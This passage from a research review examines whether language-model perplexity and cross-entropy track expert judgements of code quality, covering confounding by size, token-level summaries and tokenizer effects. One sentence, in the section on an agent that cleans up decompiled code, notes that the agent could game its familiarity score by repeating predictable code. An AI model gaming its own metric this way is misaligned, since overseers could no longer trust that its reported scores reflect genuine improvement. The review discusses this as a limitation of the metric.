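The result is odd, though, because a very surprising token should also raise perplexity. In the bug-only group, the two measures must have pointed in opposite directions for at least 34 percent of the pairs. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It also held better for some kinds of bug than for others. For wrong numbers, another model, Mellum-4B, favoured the fix by 27 to 8 on this measure when only the fix had been in the data, but by 11 to 10 when only the bug had.

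The researchers also had the models generate five continuations for each pair. In every exposure group, the models reproduced the bug without the fix far more often than the fix without the bug. They did this most often when only the bug had been in the training data, and exposure to the fix helped little. So a model can give the fix a lower perplexity and still tend to generate the bug.

Length may explain part of this mismatch, because the fixes tended to be longer than the bugs. The probability of generating a whole statement depends on its total surprisal, while perplexity depends on the average per token. Suppose a bug has 20 tokens at 0.50 bits each and its fix has 25 tokens at 0.45 bits each. The fix has the lower perplexity, but its total surprisal is 11.25 bits, compared with 10 for the bug. A model sampling from its own probabilities would generate the exact bug about 2.4 times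 as often as the exact fix.

### How much familiarity explains

The strongest evidence against the sceptical view comes from the pairs that were not in the training data. The fix still had lower perplexity in 57 percent of them, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Memorisation could not have produced this result unless the search missed many copies. The model must have learned patterns from other code that make correct statements slightly more predictable.

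A sceptic can answer that this is still familiarity, but with patterns instead of exact text. Most published code works, so a correct statement will usually resemble more of the training data than a faulty one. But a common pattern can be faulty. When the bug was a wrong or missing unary operator, such as the `!` that reverses a condition, Mellum-4B favoured the buggy version in 18 of 23 pairs, even though only the fix had been in its training data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the faulty pattern may be more common in code generally.

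In both the first view and this broader form of the sceptical view, the score measures how typical the code is. The two views differ on how often typical code is good. Familiarity also has some value in itself, because people read familiar code more easily. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* reports 18 changes submitted to five open-source projects to make names more consistent with the rest of each project, of which the maintainers accepted 14. But those changes followed each project's own conventions. An expert's sense of what is familiar comes from their career and team, and may differ a good deal from what is common in public code.

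The bug-fix experiments also test correctness rather than rated quality, and none of the five statements in the Schnappinger study is about whether the code works. To find out how much of any agreement with experts comes from exposure, researchers would need to run a similar search on rated classes and check whether the score still ranks the classes missing from the training data as the experts do.

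## Whether the signal survives a control for size

In the most direct test of cross-entropy against expert ratings, Dillmann and colleagues scored the 304 public classes that professionals had rated for the Schnappinger dataset. Classes with higher cross-entropy tended to have better ratings, the opposite of what one would expect if more predictable code were better. When they controlled for class size, the relationship reversed, and higher cross-entropy went with worse ratings.

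### The reversal

The ten models were five versions of the multilingual model Bloomz, two small models called CodeGPT, a small CodeGen model for Java, and two versions of Code Llama. The researchers removed comments and blank lines, split each class into chunks that fit the model's window, and averaged the chunks' scores, weighting each by its number of tokens. With a window of 1,536 tokens, a class of 2,000 tokens becomes one chunk of 1,536 tokens, weighted 77 percent, and one of 464, weighted 23 percent.

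They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome here was whether "strongly agree" had a probability above one half for the statement that the class is maintainable overall. This was true of 174 classes, and "a good rating" below means this outcome. The equation with both inputs is:

log-odds of a good rating = b₀ + b₁ × log(cross-entropy) + b₂ × log(logical lines)

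The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a good rating. The researchers standardised both inputs, so each coefficient gives the change in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation in that input. They published the coefficients for the Bloomz model with 1.1 billion parameters.

| Inputs | Coefficient for cross-entropy | Coefficient for size |
|---|---|---|
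| Cross-entropy alone | +1.15 | |
| Size alone | | −2.75 |
| Both | −0.80 | −3.43 |

When cross-entropy is the only input, raising it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a good rating by 3.2. When size is also an input, the same increase multiplies the odds by 0.45. A class that is average on both inputs has a 60 percent chance of a good rating. An increase of one standard deviation lowers that chance to 40 percent if it is in cross-entropy and to 5 percent if it is in size.

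The pattern was similar for the other four statements and for nine of the ten models.

### Why size can reverse the result

The classes ranged from 4 to 1,627 logical lines, with a median of 56.5. Experts tend to dislike long classes, which take longer to read and often do several jobs. One of the five statements was about whether the class should be broken into smaller pieces.

Long classes also tend to have lower cross-entropy, partly because the model has more context for most of their tokens. *StarCoder* (2023) isolates this effect by measuring its model's perplexity on the same stretches of about 1,000 tokens, first with roughly 1,000 tokens of preceding text and then with roughly 7,000. Perplexity was substantially lower with the longer context in every programming language tested. In *Code Llama* (2023), perplexity on large source files kept falling as the context grew to 100,000 tokens.

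The poorly predicted opening makes up a larger share of a short class than of a long one. Suppose the first 100 tokens of any class average 3 bits each and the rest average 1 bit. Cross-entropy is then 2 bits per token for a class of 200 tokens and 1.13 bits for a class of 1,500, even if both are equally well written. Repetition adds to the difference, because a long class has more room for blocks that resemble earlier ones.

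The table shows how this can reverse a correlation. The six classes are invented, and the ratings run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Class | Logical lines | Cross-entropy in bits | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| B | 20 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| C | 20 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| D | 400 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| E | 400 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| F | 400 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Among the three short classes, the rating falls by 0.5 points for every extra bit of cross-entropy, and among the three long ones it falls by 1 point. But a straight line fitted to all six classes rises by 0.86 points per bit, and the overall rank correlation is +0.54. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, because the short classes have both higher cross-entropy and better ratings, and this difference between the groups outweighs the trend within each.

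Similarly, in the real data, Dillmann and colleagues found almost no association between cross-entropy and ratings among small classes and a stronger one among large classes. Perhaps small classes rarely get bad ratings, which leaves little variation in their ratings to explain. A small class's cross-entropy also depends heavily on its opening tokens, which may have little to do with quality.

The published coefficients give a rough idea of how closely cross-entropy follows size. In ordinary linear regression, an input's coefficient when used alone equals its coefficient when used with a second input, plus the second input's coefficient times the correlation between the two. Logistic regression needs a correction, because leaving out a strong input also shrinks the remaining coefficient. With that correction, the published coefficients are consistent with a correlation of about −0.75 between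 log cross-entropy and log size. Size would then account for more than half of the variation in this model's scores.

This does not clearly conflict with *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, which reports no reliable link between the size of code and its perplexity. That paper compared the median file size and perplexity rank of 14 programming languages, which reveals little about how perplexity differs between long and short files in the same language. Its method also reduces the effect of a cold start, because it used up to the first 512 tokens of each file only as unscored context and its windows overlapped, unlike the chunks in the Dillmann study.

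### How much is left

After controlling for size, the 95 percent interval for the cross-entropy coefficient is −1.40 to −0.20. The association is therefore statistically significant, but it could be anything from slight to fairly strong. Dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of classes gives a rough partial correlation (the correlation left after removing the effect of the other input) of about −0.15 for cross-entropy and −0.44 for size.

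This is a better result than many code metrics have achieved. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) reports that El Emam and colleagues tested a widely used set of metrics for object-oriented classes and found that most were no longer associated with faults after controlling for class size. Because of results like this, partial correlation with size held constant became the standard test for a new metric.

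An apparent signal can vanish completely after a control for length. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied how long 32.5 million lines of TypeScript code survived before someone deleted them. One measure was the entropy of a line's characters, which depends only on how varied they are and involves no language model. In an early analysis, each unit of log entropy was associated with a 44 percent lower rate of deletion (p < 10⁻¹³⁰). Then a reader suggested that entropy was standing in for length. The statement `return;` has 2.5 bits per character, while a 33-character import line has 3.9, because a longer line has room for more different characters. Length explained 75.2 percent of the variation in entropy, and the remaining variation had no effect on survival.

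Cross-entropy did better than this in the Dillmann study, since some of its association with the expert judgements remained after the control for size. But the control may be incomplete. It measures size in lines, although two classes with the same number of lines can differ greatly in their number of tokens, and it assumes that the log-odds change linearly with log size. If either simplification is wrong, the coefficient for cross-entropy could still include some of the effect of size.

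The regression also treats the 304 classes as independent, although they come from only five projects. Art of Illusion has most of the worst classes, so its coding style alone could produce much of the remaining association. Gurov found the same problem with lines from the same repository, where nine of fifteen effects looked significant only if the analysis treated the lines as independent. Dillmann and colleagues did not control for project, so their p-value of 0.009 probably overstates the certainty.

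There is also an argument against controlling for size at all. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) points out that some properties of code hardly ever change without a change in size. Adding connections between classes usually requires more lines, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if only the connections increased. The objection is weaker for cross-entropy, because renaming every variable in a class can change its cross-entropy without adding a line.

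The controlled result shows whether cross-entropy contains information about quality beyond size. But someone who wants to replace expert ratings with the raw score needs the uncontrolled result, in which the score ranks classes in the wrong direction. For example, an expert might recommend splitting a 400-line class into several short ones. Each new class would probably have higher cross-entropy than the original, because the model would have less context for it. A company that treated low cross-entropy as a sign of quality would therefore count the split as a decline in quality.

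### Predicting the ratings

Dillmann and colleagues also tested how well the two measures predict ratings of classes that were not used to fit the regression. They divided the classes into ten parts, fitted the regression to nine and predicted the ratings in the tenth, repeating this until they had predicted ratings for every class. They counted "strongly disagree" as the good rating for the statements that a class is complex or needs breaking up.

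The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the ten language models. The second column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Statement | Guessing | Cross-entropy alone | Size alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainable overall | 57.2 | 64.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| Easy to read | 60.2 | 62.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| Meaning is clear | 51.3 | 65.7 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
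| Complex | 59.5 | 64.2 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| Should be broken up | 64.1 | 64.6 | 87.8 | 87.7 |

For overall maintainability, adding cross-entropy to size raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or between one and two classes out of 304. For readability, where naming and layout should matter most, it lowered accuracy slightly. Cross-entropy can have a significant coefficient and still add so little because size already determines most predictions, and adding cross-entropy can change them only for classes near the borderline.

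The 64.5 percent for cross-entropy alone is also less encouraging than it looks, because the regression learned from the ratings that high cross-entropy usually goes with a good rating. Someone without ratings who assumed that low cross-entropy was better would have been wrong more often than right with nine of the ten models.

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, seemed to benefit more from the extra input. Its accuracy for overall maintainability rose from 75.8 percent with size alone to 79.5 percent with both, still below the 84.2 percent that logistic regression achieved with size alone. The gain may come mostly from the random forest's poor performance with a single input.

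In this study, cross-entropy has only a weak association with expert judgements of code quality, though in the expected direction, and it adds almost no information beyond the number of lines.

One of the two CodeGPT models gave the opposite result to the other nine models. Its cross-entropy, taken alone, was higher for classes with worse ratings, which is what we would expect if more predictable code is better. Dillmann and colleagues ran it with the same code as the others and could not find the reason for the difference. A study that used only this model might have reported that cross-entropy tracks quality as expected. The reversal should not have distorted the average accuracy much, because the regression learns the direction separately for each model.

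All ten models are now old. Current ones predict code much better, but it is uncertain whether their scores would predict the ratings better. The largest Bloomz model has more than twelve times as many parameters as the smallest, and its average cross-entropy was lower, at 1.24 nats (1.79 bits) compared with 1.73 nats (2.49 bits). Yet the researchers found no significant differences in how well the models' scores predicted the ratings, apart from the inverted one. Newer models have also had more opportunity to memorise these public classes.

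Dillmann and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a whole class may be the wrong way to compare code with a model's predictions. They also note that nobody had checked whether language models write maintainable code, and suggest asking the same experts to rate some of it. They conclude that cross-entropy alone may not be enough to assess whole classes, and warn that their results may not apply to other programming languages or kinds of software.

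### Files of similar length

Another way to control for size is to compare only files of similar length. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* does this with 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines and five models released in 2025, each with roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters. In place of expert ratings, it uses CodeHealth, a commercial metric from CodeScene. CodeHealth scores each file from 1 to 10 based on the number and severity of its code smells, and CodeScene considers a score of 9 or more healthy. Earlier work found that the metric agrees well with expert ratings.

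Half of the programs were healthy and half were not, and the table compares the perplexities of the two groups. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random healthy program has higher perplexity than a random unhealthy one, minus the probability that it has lower perplexity. If healthy code were more predictable, delta would be negative.

| Model | Median perplexity, healthy | Median perplexity, unhealthy | Cliff's delta |
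|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.09 | 2.02 | +0.098 |
| GLM | 1.58 | 1.59 | −0.039 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.94 | 2.71 | +0.136 |
| Granite | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.000 |
| Qwen | 1.73 | 1.77 | −0.054 |

The differences were statistically significant for every model except Granite, but with thousands of files even a tiny difference is significant. With Qwen, which had the best result, a random healthy file had lower perplexity than a random unhealthy one about 53 percent of the time. With GPT-OSS, the healthy file had higher perplexity about 57 percent of the time. The researchers found no practically meaningful association between perplexity and code health.

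The way the researchers chose the programs may have hidden a real correlation. They wanted code that a language model could improve, so they kept only programs with at least one code smell. This removed about 94 percent of the distinct Python programs in their source, including all those without a detected flaw. Very bad code was also rare, as few programs scored below 7. The study therefore compared somewhat flawed code with rather more flawed code, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. But the narrow range does not explain why two of the five models favoured the unhealthy code.

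The programs also came from programming contests, where people write quickly and seldom have to maintain the result. Single-letter names and dense logic are normal in such code, so a model may predict them easily. Before the comparison, the researchers removed the files with the highest perplexity, many of which contained enormous numbers or very long strings. They reported removing about 5 percent of the files, but the published counts imply about 11 percent for GPT-OSS.

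Markus Borg, the lead author, and Adam Tornhill both work for CodeScene. The paper compares the company's CodeHealth metric with perplexity and recommends CodeHealth for deciding where to use AI tools, so CodeScene benefits if perplexity does poorly. But the researchers published their analysis and openly discuss the limits of contest code. Their result is good evidence that perplexity does not track CodeHealth in contest code, and weaker evidence about how experts would judge ordinary software.

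Even among files of 60 to 120 lines, perplexity still correlated weakly with size. For four of the models, it fell slightly as the number of tokens rose, with rank correlations between −0.20 and −0.25, while for GPT-OSS it rose slightly. The number of lines had almost no correlation with perplexity except in GPT-OSS, where it was about +0.20. A study that controls only for the number of lines may therefore miss part of the effect of length.

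### Tests with newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the Dillmann analysis with current models. Wang and Barr come closest, because they used the same 304 classes and five other sets of rated code, 1,100 items in all. Their three code models were newer than most of Dillmann's but had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

They began with 228 candidate features, including the perplexity of the whole source, its surprisal per byte and several measures of size. They ranked these features by repeatedly fitting a regression that pushes the coefficients of less useful features to zero, each time on a different 70 percent of the items. The final eleven features included five local surprisal features but neither of the whole-source scores.

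Whole-source perplexity may still contain information beyond size, because the candidates also included detailed surprisal features that overlap with it and may have taken its place. The number of lines was also left out of the final eleven features, even though it was a good predictor for some of the datasets.

In Wang and Barr's tests, the number of logical lines had a rank correlation of −0.57 with readability ratings for the 304 classes, but only −0.14 for the short Virginia snippets. A strong result for cross-entropy on short snippets would therefore need less correction for size, but it might not carry over to whole classes, which vary far more in length.

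Other ways of summarising surprisal are also affected by size. Rong and colleagues note that longer code has more opportunities to contain an extremely surprising token. A score based on the highest surprisal would therefore tend to rise with length, whereas the average tends to fall.

A better replication would give every token a similar amount of preceding text, so that short classes were not at a disadvantage. It would also measure size in tokens as well as lines, and compare classes within the same project. The ratings and Dillmann's code are public, so such a study would require little new work.

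## Whether token surprisals can be combined into one score for a function

Surprisal seems informative for single expressions, but for classes, cross-entropy adds almost no information beyond a line count. Functions fall between the two in length. Rong and colleagues tested whether combining the surprisals of a function's tokens gives a score that predicts how hard the function is to understand. None of the simple combinations they tried predicted this reliably, although their samples were small.

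### Three tests

The researchers scored each function with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a smaller version of the model that Abdelsalam and colleagues compared with brain recordings. They calculated the perplexity of the whole function, which ranks functions the same way cross-entropy does, and the perplexity of its most surprising token.

For the 50 Java methods from Scalabrino's experiment, difficulty was the share of comprehension questions that participants got wrong. Another test used 20 JavaScript and Python functions. For these, 48 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Dallas had tried to work out the exact output, and difficulty was the share of their 121 answers, about six per function, that were wrong for each function. The last test used the 171 pairs of methods from before and after a reviewer's suggestion. If surprisal tracks difficulty, the older version should usually have the higher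 score.

| Code | Result | Whole function | Most surprising token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Java methods | Rank correlation with difficulty | 0.18 (p = 0.20) | 0.23 (p = 0.10) |
| 20 output-prediction tasks | Rank correlation with difficulty | 0.26 (p = 0.27) | 0.33 (p = 0.16) |
| 171 pairs | Older version has the higher score | 47% | 44% |

More surprising functions were slightly harder in both sets of comprehension data, but chance could easily explain this. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between the whole-function score and difficulty is −0.10 to 0.44 for the Java methods and −0.21 to 0.63 for the output tasks, so these samples cannot distinguish a moderate relationship from none. Noise in the answers further widens the range of plausible true correlations. If the average result for a Java method has a reliability of about 0.4, an observed correlation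 of 0.44 would correspond to a true one of about 0.7.

The 171 pairs are firmer evidence. The interval around 47 percent runs from about 40 to 55 percent, so the score cannot favour the improved version much more than half the time. Surprisal ought to do well in this kind of comparison, because the two versions share most of their code. It may fail because reviewers often ask for more specific wording, which can be less predictable. The developer at Microsoft who changed `res` to `queryResults` may well have raised the method's surprisal.

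### Why the scores might have failed

Rong and colleagues looked for explanations in the distribution of surprisal, the human answers and the choice of model. They found that a few tokens in each function have very high perplexities. When they grouped tokens by role, such as variable, literal or type, the 95th percentile in a typical group was about 75 times the median.

They then capped each method's token perplexities at their 80th percentile, which reduced the ratio from 75 to about 3.7. Capping at the 90th percentile reduced it to 13, and capping at the 70th reduced it to 1.9.

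Some of the extreme tokens were in conditions and loops, where a reader might struggle. Others were rare names, literals, type names or separators. Capping treats them all alike, so it removes confusing conditions along with unusual product codes.

Extreme tokens are probably not the main reason the scores failed, though. Extreme values don't affect a function's median token perplexity, and they barely affect its 70th or 80th percentile. Yet on the Java methods, the correlations of these summaries with difficulty were between −0.05 and 0.06, lower than for the whole-function score. On the output tasks, they were between 0.25 and 0.34, again not significant. If extreme tokens had been obscuring a clear relationship between the other tokens' perplexity and difficulty, these summaries should have shown it.

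A token's position also affects its surprisal. In all the models Rong and colleagues tried, surprisal had larger extremes near the start of a method, where there is little earlier text to predict from. A method's first tokens include its name and parameters, which may have high surprisal without being hard for a person to understand.

The researchers considered a function's label unclear if 40 to 60 percent of the human answers were correct, which applied to 25 of the 50 Java methods and 8 of the 20 output tasks. Leaving these out raised the correlation for the 90th-percentile summary from 0.12 to 0.24 on the Java methods but lowered the correlations for all four percentile summaries on the output tasks. No result was significant.

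Splitting functions this way is questionable in any case, because a function with half of its answers correct may simply be of medium difficulty. Chance also has a large effect with so few answers. Suppose half of all students would get a function's output right, and six students try it. The observed share falls between 40 and 60 percent only if exactly three succeed, which happens 31 percent of the time. In the other 69 percent of cases, the function would count as having a clear label.

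### How much the model matters

The researchers repeated the analysis with nine models, using only the functions with clear labels. For each model, they correlated difficulty with the median and the 80th percentile of token perplexity. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Java methods, 80th percentile | Java methods, median | Output tasks, 80th percentile | Output tasks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
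| Qwen, 7B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Qwen, 32B | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| Yi, 9B | 0.38 | 0.24 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.64 |
| Code Llama, 7B | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

The most striking correlation is −0.64 for DeepSeek-Coder, which would mean that functions with higher surprisal were easier. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.025), but it is based on only 12 functions, and its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.89 to −0.10. With 12 functions, only correlations beyond about ±0.58 are significant, so any significant result will look strong. The researchers calculated 36 correlations in this comparison, and one or two would be significant by chance even if surprisal were unrelated to difficulty.

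The direction of the correlation depended more on the dataset than on the model. All 18 correlations on the Java methods were positive, and 17 of the 18 on the output tasks were negative. The 18 results on each dataset are not independent, because every model scored the same few functions and many of the models were trained on similar code. Still, the pattern suggests that choosing a better model would not fix the problem by itself. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than the 7-billion one.

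Small details of an analysis can matter as much as the choice of model. Rong and colleagues report two correlations for the median score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 25 Java methods, 0.02 in one analysis and 0.26 in another. The analyses may have used different versions of the model or counted different tokens.

### Mean, peak or percentile

Scoring a function requires choosing how to summarise its tokens' surprisals. Suppose a function has 100 tokens, of which 70 have a surprisal of 0.1 bits, 20 have 1 bit, 8 have 4 bits and 2 have 14 bits. A programmer then rewrites the function so that the two most surprising tokens have 4 bits each.

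| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal (cross-entropy) | 0.87 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Mean of the token perplexities | 330 | 2.75 |
| Highest surprisal | 14 bits | 4 bits |
| 80th percentile of surprisal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean surprisal after capping at the 80th percentile | 0.37 bits | 0.37 bits |

The mean of the token perplexities depends almost entirely on the two extreme tokens, because a surprisal of 14 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 16,384. Cross-entropy is much less sensitive to them because it averages the logarithms. Percentiles and capping make the score stable, but the score then doesn't reflect the change at all. That is good if the two tokens were a harmless name but hides a problem if they were a confusing condition, and none of these summaries can be used to tell which they were.

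Rong and colleagues recommend combining surprisal within meaningful units, such as conditions, expressions and statements, and separating important surprises from incidental ones. Wang and Barr's readability model already works somewhat like this. When they removed its five surprisal features, the model's average rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.63 to 0.54. This drop probably slightly overstates what the features contribute, because Wang and Barr did not choose new features to replace them. A separate model with 18 features, none based on surprisal, reached 0.55.

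The two papers disagree about literals. Rong and colleagues list rare literals among the incidental surprises that a score should discount. But in Wang and Barr's model, the most surprising literals are a useful feature and generally have the largest weight of the five surprisal features. Unexplained numbers and encoded strings make code look less readable, even if some are necessary. The disagreement may also come from the human data, since Wang and Barr predict readability ratings and Rong and colleagues predict correct answers.

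### Context at the start of a function

Limited context raises surprisal in ordinary language too. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) calculated the surprisal of words in Spanish texts twice, first given everything before them in the passage and then given only the previous three words. Mean surprisal rose from 4.64 to 7.48 bits with the shorter context, but the two sets of values correlated at 0.95. If code behaves similarly, giving every token equally little context would raise the scores without changing their order much. But scoring a function on its own is a problem because it gives the first tokens almost no context and the last ones plenty.

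One solution is to exclude the opening from the average, as *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* does, which could leave up to half of a short file unscored. That is acceptable for comparing languages, but a 100-token function's score would omit its name, its parameters and perhaps its most important condition. Another solution is to give the model the preceding code in the file as unscored context, but moving the function within the file would then change its score.

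Wang and Barr measure how much extra context lowers the surprisal of short names, such as `i` or `n`. They score the same names with 32 and then with 256 tokens of preceding code. A large drop means that the name makes sense only in light of something much earlier, which a reader would have to remember or look up. In their model, larger drops go with lower readability.

### Bits per token or bits per byte

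Many researchers divide total surprisal by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens, so that scores depend less on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the number of bytes depends only on the text, so bits per byte are directly comparable across tokenizers.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this is wrong. They consider untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability:

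bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

Scoring in bits per byte reduces the tokenizer's influence but does not remove it. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to encode, and the two effects do not cancel. On the same English text, untrained models using two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The best vocabulary size for an untrained model also varied between English, code and other languages.

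Even with a single model and tokenizer, the choice of unit can change which of two functions looks worse. Suppose both functions are 400 bytes long.

| Function | Total surprisal in bits | Tokens | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 240 | 160 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Function A scores higher per token, but function B scores higher per byte. Bits per byte tends to favour long names, because the last letters of a long word are usually easy to predict. This may suit a readability score, since descriptive names are often longer, but it would also reward wordiness.

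### Comments and a metric already in use

Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, built a score that makes many of these choices. They wanted an AI agent to clean up decompiled code, which is source code that a tool reconstructs from a finished program. Such code often works like the original but has names like `iVar1` and `param_2`. The score for familiarity uses average surprisal per token from Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model:

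familiarity = 1 − average surprisal / 10

They combine this with a score for structural simplicity, based on branching, nesting and length, and one for idiomatic quality, based on how many problems a code checker finds per line:

readability = 0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × idiomatic quality

If the cleaned-up code does not compile into a program structurally similar to the original, they multiply the result by 0.1. In one of their examples, a function with an average surprisal of 1.8 has a familiarity of 0.82. It also scores 0.68 for simplicity and 0.71 for idiomatic quality, which gives it a readability of 0.74.

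Archibald and Thijssen remove comments before calculating surprisal because they found that comments raise it significantly and that "well-documented code would be unfairly penalised". They do not report the size of the effect. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* scored 2,232 files with and without their comments. Perplexity was again significantly higher with comments, probably because ordinary language is harder to predict than code.

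Suppose a function has 100 code tokens with an average surprisal of 1.2, and a developer adds a helpful comment of 20 tokens averaging 3.5. The overall average rises to 1.58 and familiarity falls from 0.88 to 0.84, even though the function is now easier to understand. Licence notices have the opposite effect because models predict them easily. Stripping comments avoids both distortions, but then neither good nor misleading documentation affects the score.

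Another option is to leave the comments in the input but average the surprisals of only the code tokens, so that a comment can help the model predict the code after it. Wang and Barr tried features that measured this help, and others that measured whether comments matched the code. Their final model used none of these features, the best of which ranked 44th out of 228. The human ratings may not reflect the value of comments consistently enough for such features to be useful.

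Surprisal has little influence on Archibald and Thijssen's final score. Dividing it by 10 leaves most ordinary code near the top of the familiarity scale. For example, the averages of 1.24 and 1.73 nats from the Dillmann study would give familiarity scores of 0.88 and 0.83, a difference that would change the readability score by less than 0.02. In the experiments on 210 simple C programs, most of the improvement came from getting the code to compile and fixing idiomatic problems, while familiarity changed little.

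Archibald and Thijssen consider familiarity hard to manipulate, but Sengamedu and Zhao's work on repetitive code suggests that an agent could improve its familiarity score by repeating predictable code. The limits on length and program structure would discourage this. A bigger weakness is that the same score guided the agent and measured its success. Archibald and Thijssen acknowledge this and say that comparing the score with human judgements is a priority for future work.

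### Differences between programming languages

*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* compared 14 programming languages by measuring the perplexity of 12 models on 2,254 files from 881 public projects, with 161 files per language. The differences between languages were largely the same across models. The correlation between two models' median perplexities for the 14 languages was typically about 0.95 and always above 0.85. Perplexity was consistently low for Java and high for Shell.

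This agreement is compatible with the unstable results of Rong and colleagues. A median over 161 files removes most of the variation between individual files, and the differences between languages are large. Two models can therefore both rank Shell as less predictable than Java but rank the predictability of two Java methods in opposite orders.

The ranking of the languages was also fairly similar on different code. For nine languages that also appear in an older collection of test files, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Removing comments lowered perplexity but barely changed the ranking.

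The researchers looked for the cause of these differences, with mixed results. Newer languages tended to have lower perplexity (rank correlation −0.73). So did languages with strict rules about data types, compared with scripting languages, perhaps because such rules limit what can come next, but this difference was not quite significant (p ≈ 0.06). Languages with a larger share of one model's training projects had somewhat lower perplexity (correlation −0.44). This was not significant either, but a test on only 14 languages could easily miss a real effect.

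A fair comparison would therefore rank each function only against others in the same language. Rong and colleagues' 20 output tasks mix JavaScript and Python, so a difference between the languages could have distorted those correlations.

### Which models can score code

Most companies that sell access to closed models do not provide the token probabilities needed to score existing code. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, Gemini 3 models no longer return log probabilities, and this is intentional.

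OpenAI's service has been only slightly more open. The forum discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message according to which reasoning models do not support log probabilities. A user in another discussion, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them after turning reasoning off, but only for text the model had generated. Anthropic's developer reference page *Messages*, which describes how to send text to Claude and receive a reply, lists no request option for token probabilities.

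Probabilities for generated text are not enough to score an existing function. Asking a model to repeat the function would mostly measure how well it can copy, since the function would already be in its input. A user could send the function up to each token and look for that token among the model's most likely continuations, but this would take one request per token and would fail for the most surprising tokens, which would not be on the list.

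The forum posts are about the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 series, and later models may have different rules. Researchers still use open-weight models for surprisal. Wang and Barr asked GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, to rate readability directly, but they calculated surprisal with three open-weight models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Their readability model had an average correlation between 0.61 and 0.63 whichever of the three they used, although they had chosen its features partly for being stable across those same models.

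## How the score treats human-written and model-written code

Language models write a growing share of new software, so the code a company scores today is usually a mixture of human and model code. The scorer is also a language model, and it may give generated code a low cross-entropy because both models tend to make the same choices, whether or not those choices are good. A difference in score between a developer's file and a generated one would then partly reflect who wrote each file.

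### Why generated code can score low

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens at some point in a program. The average surprisal at that point depends on how often the code's author picks each token.

| Author | Share of each choice | Average surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.80 |
| The model, sampling from its own probabilities | 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.16 |
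| The model, always taking the likeliest token | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.51 |

In general, if q is the distribution of the author's choices and p is the scoring model's distribution, then:

average surprisal = entropy of q + divergence of q from p

The entropy measures how varied the author's choices are, and the divergence measures how poorly the model's probabilities match those choices. For the human programmers in the example, the entropy is 1.52 bits and the divergence is 0.28 bits. When a model scores code sampled from its own probabilities, the divergence is zero. If the model instead wrote the code by always choosing its most likely token, the entropy is zero and all 0.51 bits are divergence, because the model gave that token a probability of only 0.7.

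In practice, the scorer is often a different model from the one that wrote the code, and it does not see the prompt, so the size of model-written code's advantage has to be measured.

### Predictability by author

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, had three language models write a new version of each of 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from its description and signature. They used DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages. The third model was OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for Python and Java, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B for C.

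The researchers calculated cross-entropy with n-gram models, which count short token sequences, as Hindle and colleagues did. Scoring every function with a large neural model would have taken too much computation, and the human-written functions might have been in its training data. For each author and language, they removed the comments, trained an n-gram model on 90 percent of the functions and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. Sequences longer than six tokens hardly improved the predictions.

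DeepSeek's code was the most predictable when each model was trained and tested on one author's code. Its cross-entropy was 4.31 bits per token in Python, 3.43 in Java and 3.69 in C, compared with 5.06, 4.33 and 4.61 for human code. But ChatGPT's Python was less predictable than human Python, at 5.26 bits per token, and Qwen's C was as predictable as human C.

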